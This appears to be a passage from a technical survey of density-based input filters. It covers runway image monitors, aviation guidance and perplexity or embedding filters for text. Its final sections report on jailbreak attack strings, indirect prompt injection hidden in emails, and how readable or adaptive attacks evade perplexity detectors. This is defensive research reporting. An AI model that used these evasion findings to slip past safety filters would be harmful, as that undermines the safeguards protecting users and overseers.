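The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the detector's error rate without a monitor. On 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen, that rate was 0.202. The last column of the table, which can be calculated from the other columns, gives the error rate among the images the system accepted.

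| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate when accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Position limits | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Detector's features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Position and features | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

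The image filter rejected 19.1% of the images and reduced the hazard by about a fifth, from 0.202 to 0.161. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced it nearly as much, to 0.163. The detector was wrong on 21.5% of the rejected images and 19.9% of the accepted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

All three monitors together halved the hazard to 0.105, but they also blocked images that the system would have gotten right, amounting to 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. The last column only partly supports this. Adding the image filter to the other two monitors left the error rate among accepted images practically unchanged, although it blocked another 10.8% of images that the detector got right. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of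 availability too high for a safety-critical system.

The filter also rejected more images than its cut-offs would predict. With a cut-off of 1% at each end of each statistic, for example, it should reject at most 8% of images like those in its training data. The detector's training images showed only 22 runways, so many of the 79 test runways probably looked different from those without being harder to find.

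#### When the images are damaged

A filter like this is more useful when something is wrong with the image. Dario and colleagues damaged the test images in five ways at three strengths each. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the position limits could not detect the damage. The table gives the filter's results for some of these tests as a percentage of all images.

| Images | Wrong without a filter | Wrong and accepted | Right and rejected |
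|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20.2 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1 | 0.0 | 57.9 |
| Medium fog | 26.1 | 6.2 | 58.7 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 |

With heavy noise, the filter stopped every image, and the detector would have been wrong on most of them. The monitor that used the detector's features caught only 4.7 of the 81.6 percentage points of error. This is the study's strongest evidence for a separate input filter, because damage to the input that disrupts the task model can also disrupt a monitor that depends on that model's features.

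The filter also caught defocus blur, which tends to give an image a higher likelihood than a sharp one. A two-sided limit on the amount of edges catches this blur because it rejects images with too few edges as well as those with too many. All four statistics missed frosted blur at medium strength. The filter rejected 19.4% of those images, about the same share as for undamaged ones, although the detector's error rate had nearly doubled.

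Light noise and fog illustrate Guérin and colleagues' objection. The detector was still right on 68% of the images with light noise, but the filter rejected nearly all of them. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such damage is rare. That reasoning is sound for a faulty camera, but fog is common at some airports, so engineers there would do better to add foggy images to the training data.

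### What to do with a rejected input

A rejection improves safety only if the system then does something better than use the task model's answer. It has several options:

- It can abstain and report that it has no prediction. This suits a rainfall forecast that nobody urgently needs.
- It can pass the case to a person. Bomatter and Gouk suggest this for EEGs, and McAllister and colleagues' robot asks for help.
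- It can use a fallback, such as the average rainfall for the month.
- It can request new data. A clinic can repeat an EEG after checking the equipment, and a landing aircraft's camera soon takes another picture.

Sometimes the system can repair the input instead. If a filter rejects every recording from one clinic, a technician may find that the machine there takes 200 samples a second, and software can convert the recordings to 100. The problem is easier to find if the filter reports which statistic was unusual, as the runway filter can.

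The value of a fallback can be calculated. If the system rejects a share $r$ of inputs and the fallback is wrong on a share $q$ of them, the total error rate is

$$\text{total error} = \text{residual hazard} + r\,q$$

This is lower than the task model's own error rate only if

$$q < \frac{\text{safety gain}}{r}$$

The right-hand side is the task model's error rate on the rejected inputs. For the undamaged runway images, it is 21.5%. A fallback that is wrong 5% of the time would reduce the total error from 20.2% to 17.1%, while one wrong 30% of the time would raise it to 21.8%. For images with heavy noise, any fallback that is wrong less than 81.6% of the time would reduce the total error. For the EEG test with SITN, the limit is about 45%.

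The same calculation applies to a person, but a person's error rate may depend on the filter. Someone who has to check thousands of good inputs for each bad one may stop looking carefully. McAllister and colleagues' assumption that human help always prevents a crash is therefore optimistic, especially if the person has only two seconds to react.

The consequences of abstaining also depend on the system. A laboratory can leave a blood test unreported until the next day, but an aircraft keeps moving while its runway detector gives no output. The detector's designers have to decide how many images in a row it can reject before the crew should take over or abandon the landing.

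### What European aviation guidance expects

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for input monitoring in its guidance on machine learning (second issue, March 2024). Designers first define the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the machine-learning component should work. The system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within this domain, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution".

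The limits on an aircraft's position and attitude check the range of the inputs. A density filter could help check their distribution, because it can detect an unusual combination of values that are each within their limits. The objective doesn't name a method, so a filter on four image statistics and one based on a flow model could both be candidates.

EASA doesn't treat input monitoring as sufficient. In the same guidance, it asks for an indication of confidence in each output, and for checks that the outputs and the confidence stay within specified limits. The system should also record the results of this monitoring. Engineers can then look for gradual drift in the inputs, which a filter that judges one input at a time may miss, and investigators can reconstruct what happened before an accident.

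Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, read the guidance as also requiring a check on the model's internal representation of the scene. They split the features of a runway model into 512 recurring patterns and trained a small classifier on them to judge whether the model had found enough of the runway to be reliable. The classifier used only 34 of the patterns and had an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set. Unlike a filter on the input alone, such a monitor can reject an ordinary-looking image in which the model has failed to recognise the runway.

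The European rules are still developing. EASA (2026) lists a proposed third issue of the guidance, published in June 2026, and a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It also warns that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Designers therefore have to plan and test both the input filter and what the crew will do after it rejects an input.

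## Filtering text, and inputs written by an attacker

Every filter described so far screens measurements or images. For text, the density model can be an ordinary autoregressive language model, which predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### Perplexity

Each extra token lowers the log-likelihood, so a filter with a fixed threshold would mostly reject long texts. Text filters therefore average over the $T$ tokens and usually convert the result to perplexity:

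$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A high perplexity means the text is improbable. Suppose a weather technician reports "Pressure fell sharply overnight", and a language model gives the four words probabilities of 0.02, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. The perplexity is about 18, the same as if each word were picked at random from 18 equally likely words. If an encoding error turns the last word into a symbol with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises to about 266.

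Averaging perplexity over a long text can hide a short garbled passage. Suppose that 20 garbled tokens have a perplexity of 5,000 and the normal text around them has a perplexity of 20. The perplexity of the whole message is 316 if it has 40 tokens, but only 26 if it has 400. Some filters therefore compute perplexity in short windows and use the highest value.

A perplexity filter is good at catching random characters and wrongly decoded text, such as "Ã©" in place of "é". But it also flags good text that is hard to predict. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, examined about 175,000 normal prompts to language models. They found high perplexity for some single words and short phrases, particularly those with code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English. Short texts tend to have higher perplexity because their first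 words have little context. In the technician's report, the word "Pressure" alone has a perplexity of 50. A rare surname can also raise the perplexity of a good sentence.

The scores also depend on which language model computes them. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) uses perplexity to detect machine-written text rather than to filter inputs. It did worse on multilingual text with GPT-2, an older and mostly English model, than with GPT-Neo, which had more varied training data. An input filter built on GPT-2 might reject many Swahili messages that the task model could answer well.

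### Changes of style and changes of meaning

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compares perplexity with a classifier's confidence. It distinguishes a background shift, which changes a text's style or subject but not the features that determine its label, from a semantic shift, which changes those features. Moving from film reviews to restaurant reviews is mostly a background shift for a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative, while a new topic is a semantic shift for a classifier of news topics.

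They trained GPT-2 on the familiar texts to compute perplexity, and trained a classifier of similar size to compute the MSP. The table shows some of the AUROCs.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from other genres (MNLI) | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
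| Encyclopedia entries in four classes | Entries in other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Similar pairs with a phrase repeated five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |

Perplexity did better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on 11 of the 12 background shifts tested, but the MSP did better on both shifts to new classes. A news article on a new topic still reads like news, so most of its words are as predictable as before.

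Detecting a background shift isn't always useful. The film-review classifier was right on 93.8% of film reviews and 94.4% of business reviews, so a filter that rejected the business reviews would have prevented few errors and discarded many correct predictions. On the sentence pairs from other genres, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.9%, so a filter could have been more useful there.

The last row of the table shows a reversal like those for images and the stuck barometer. The added phrase was "and true is true", and each repetition is easier to predict than the one before, so the average perplexity falls.

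### Distances between embeddings

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) studies models that write one text in response to another, such as a summary of an article. It first tests the perplexity of the model's own output. This is closer to the MSP than to an input filter, because it measures the summary and not the article. For a model trained on BBC articles, the AUROC on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail was 0.424, worse than guessing. The model sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that can be easy to predict even though it is useless as a summary.

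Distances between embeddings worked better. An embedding is a list of features that represents a text. Ren and colleagues computed it by averaging the model's features for each token of the article. They measured the embedding's Mahalanobis distance from the average training article, then subtracted its distance from the average of a broad collection of web pages. The second distance acts like the background model in a likelihood ratio. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC was 0.651 with the first distance alone and 0.828 with the difference. On transcripts of casual chats, which are much less like news, the AUROC was 0.995 with the first distance and 0.999 with the difference.

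The method also helped with translation, but it failed on legal texts, with an AUROC of 0.389. The legal texts shared more single words with the training data than any other test set did, which may be why every method that Ren and colleagues tried did poorly on them.

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated the summarisation test on four sources of unfamiliar text. Output perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.638, and the plain Mahalanobis distance on the articles had 0.884. They argue that averaging features over a text's tokens discards useful information. For example, suppose every good text has one token with features near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while every bad text has one near (1, −1) and another near (−1, 1). The average is then near (0, 0) for every text, so no distance between averages can separate good texts from bad ones.

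Their method learns which tokens to weight more heavily instead of weighting them all equally, and its average AUROC was 0.989. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar articles, it accepted 4.7% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 27.8% for the next best method. On translation, however, it accepted 70.4% of the unfamiliar sentences. Single sentences give a detector less information than whole articles, so a high score on summarisation is a poor guide to how well a filter would screen short messages.

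All these embeddings come from the task model, so none of these detectors is a separate filter.

### What "in-distribution" means for a general language model

A summariser of BBC articles has a clear training distribution, but a chatbot trained on much of the web does not. Its training data probably includes recipes, computer code, spam, badly decoded pages and published examples of attacks. Text of these kinds therefore counts as in-distribution, even if the chatbot's owner wants to block some of it. A density model fitted to the same data would accept almost any fluent text.

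General models still receive unfamiliar inputs. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that even very large models remain limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong on rare cases or in new settings. But the unfamiliar part may be a fact rather than the wording. A question about a storm that happened after training looks much like a question about an older storm, so perplexity gives little warning that the answer is missing from the training data.

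Engineers can define the inputs more precisely for a narrow application. They can collect requests that the application should handle and fit the density model to those. In-distribution then means "like the intended use", so a recipe is out-of-distribution for a news summariser even if the language model behind it was trained on recipes.

*Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) does this for computer security. It trains a language model on a system's normal logs, the records that programs keep of their activity. It then computes the perplexity of each new entry given earlier ones and flags the entry if its perplexity is above a threshold. The earlier entries matter because an entry can be ordinary by itself but strange after them. The method relies on attacks producing entries with unusual words, syntax or order, so it would miss an attack that leaves only ordinary records.

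*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a general chatbot, using about 40,000 acceptable prompts. Three encoders turn each prompt into embeddings, and for each encoder the method computes four numbers that describe how the prompt lies among its neighbours. It then fits a density to the resulting 12 numbers, so the density model only has to learn a few statistics, as with DoSE. But two of the four numbers depend on the other incoming prompts, so the same prompt can get different scores in different batches.

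When the method caught 95% of the offensive tweets in OffensEval, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of acceptable prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best specialised safety model. But the acceptable prompts were instructions for an assistant and came from different datasets, so a detector could do well on this test just by distinguishing tweets from instructions. Such a detector might also flag friendly tweets. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer wrongly refused requests than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, which is more relevant to whether harmless users would get an answer.

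### Images made to fool a classifier

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed in *PixelDefend* that images altered slightly to fool a classifier have a low density under the training distribution. They trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and gave it images in which attacks had changed each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The attacks noticeably lowered the images' log-likelihood, although the PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier. They ranked each image's likelihood among those of the training images to get a p-value, and used it to detect the attacks.

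They also tried to repair the images by making small changes that raise each image's likelihood, then passing the result to the unchanged classifier. On CIFAR-10, this increased accuracy under the strongest attack from 32% to 70%.

Random changes of the same size also lowered the likelihood, although they harmed the classifier much less. The density model may therefore have been detecting faint noise, which such models detect very well, more than anything specific to an attack.

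Choi and colleagues reply that an attacker can fool the density model too. They tested VAEs on inputs altered to get a high likelihood. The AUROC was 0 with a model trained on MNIST and 0.001 with one trained on FashionMNIST, so the altered inputs almost always got a higher likelihood than real images. WAIC, which penalises disagreement between several models, detected the same inputs perfectly. But the alterations targeted the likelihood, so the result doesn't show that WAIC would withstand an attack designed against it.

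An attacker can also make a good image look improbable without visibly changing it, so that the filter blocks an input it should accept. Repairing images by raising their likelihood also makes unfamiliar images harder to reject. A house number, for example, already has a higher density than most CIFAR-10 photographs before the repair.

von Baußnern and colleagues, who fitted a flow to a random selection of a network's internal numbers, rely partly on secrecy. They assume that the attacker has no access to the detector or to the selection.

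### Unreadable attack strings in text

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, researchers published a program that generates strings of text which, when added to such a request, can make a chatbot answer it. The strings usually look like gibberish, so filtering out text with high perplexity was an obvious defence.

Alon and Kamfonas generated about 1,400 prompts of this kind and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the relevant ones were above 200. Some normal prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, but many of these normal prompts were very short, while the attacks were long. They therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test, and they report that it resolved the false alarms. Unlike a density filter, the classifier needed examples of attacks for training.

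Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested perplexity alone with five chatbots in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested it at Google DeepMind in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They studied a different threat, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email that the model reads for its user. The table gives both papers' results for unreadable attacks.

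| Filter | Attacks caught | Normal inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, whole prompt | 99–100% | 6.3% |
| Jain and colleagues, windows of 10 tokens | 100% | 8.9% |
| Shi and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Shi and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Shi and colleagues, windows of 20 tokens | 90.5% | 0.5% |

The two groups set their thresholds differently, which may explain much of the difference in false alarms. Shi and colleagues set theirs to give a chosen false positive rate on harmless emails. Jain and colleagues used the highest perplexity among harmful requests without an attack string, so their procedure did not control how many normal prompts the filter would flag. With windows, it flagged between 2.5% and 16% of normal prompts, depending on the chatbot. Jain and colleagues call such losses untenable. If one prompt in 1,000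 were an attack, about 98% of the flagged prompts would be harmless.

Their threshold also lets through every plainly worded harmful request in that collection, because perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, not what the writer wants. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 human-written attacks in its test, and Shi and colleagues found that perplexity worked poorly against attacks in readable language. These results show that even if adversarial prompts must deviate from natural language, as Ganguly and colleagues argue, the deviation can be too small for perplexity to detect. Embeddings could do better because they reflect what a text is about.

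*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports a similar weakness with another automated attack, which raised the text's highest perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples. Perplexity also varied so much between examples that any single threshold would have caused many false alarms or many misses. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* instead looks for individual suspicious tokens, taking their neighbours into account. This could help a system find the adversarial part of a long prompt, but it still depends on the attack text being hard for the language model to predict.

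Detectors often fail against attackers who know about them, even when they stop attackers who don't. Shi and colleagues found this with many of the defences they tested.

### A density filter among other defences

Perplexity is still useful as a first check that takes little computation. A language model already computes token probabilities, so Shi and colleagues expect reusing them to add little or no computation. A separate small model requires more computation, but engineers can then keep the same filter when they replace the chatbot.

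Jain and colleagues suggest passing a flagged prompt to another defence, such as a second model that paraphrases it, instead of discarding it. Paraphrasing usually preserves a normal instruction but disrupts an unreadable attack string, so a user whose code or Swahili triggered the filter can still get an answer. The other defences also have to run on prompts that the filter accepts, because some of those are readable attacks.

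The strongest defence in Shi and colleagues' tests compared the model's proposed action with the user's request, without examining the suspicious text. If the user asked for a summary of an email and the model tried to send an email, the check could flag the action. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the check would block legitimate actions.

A general chatbot can therefore use a density filter to catch broken text and crude attacks, and other defences for harmful requests in fluent language. In a narrow application, the filter can also reject requests outside the system's purpose. For example, a news summariser can reject a recipe without anyone having to decide whether the sender was an attacker.
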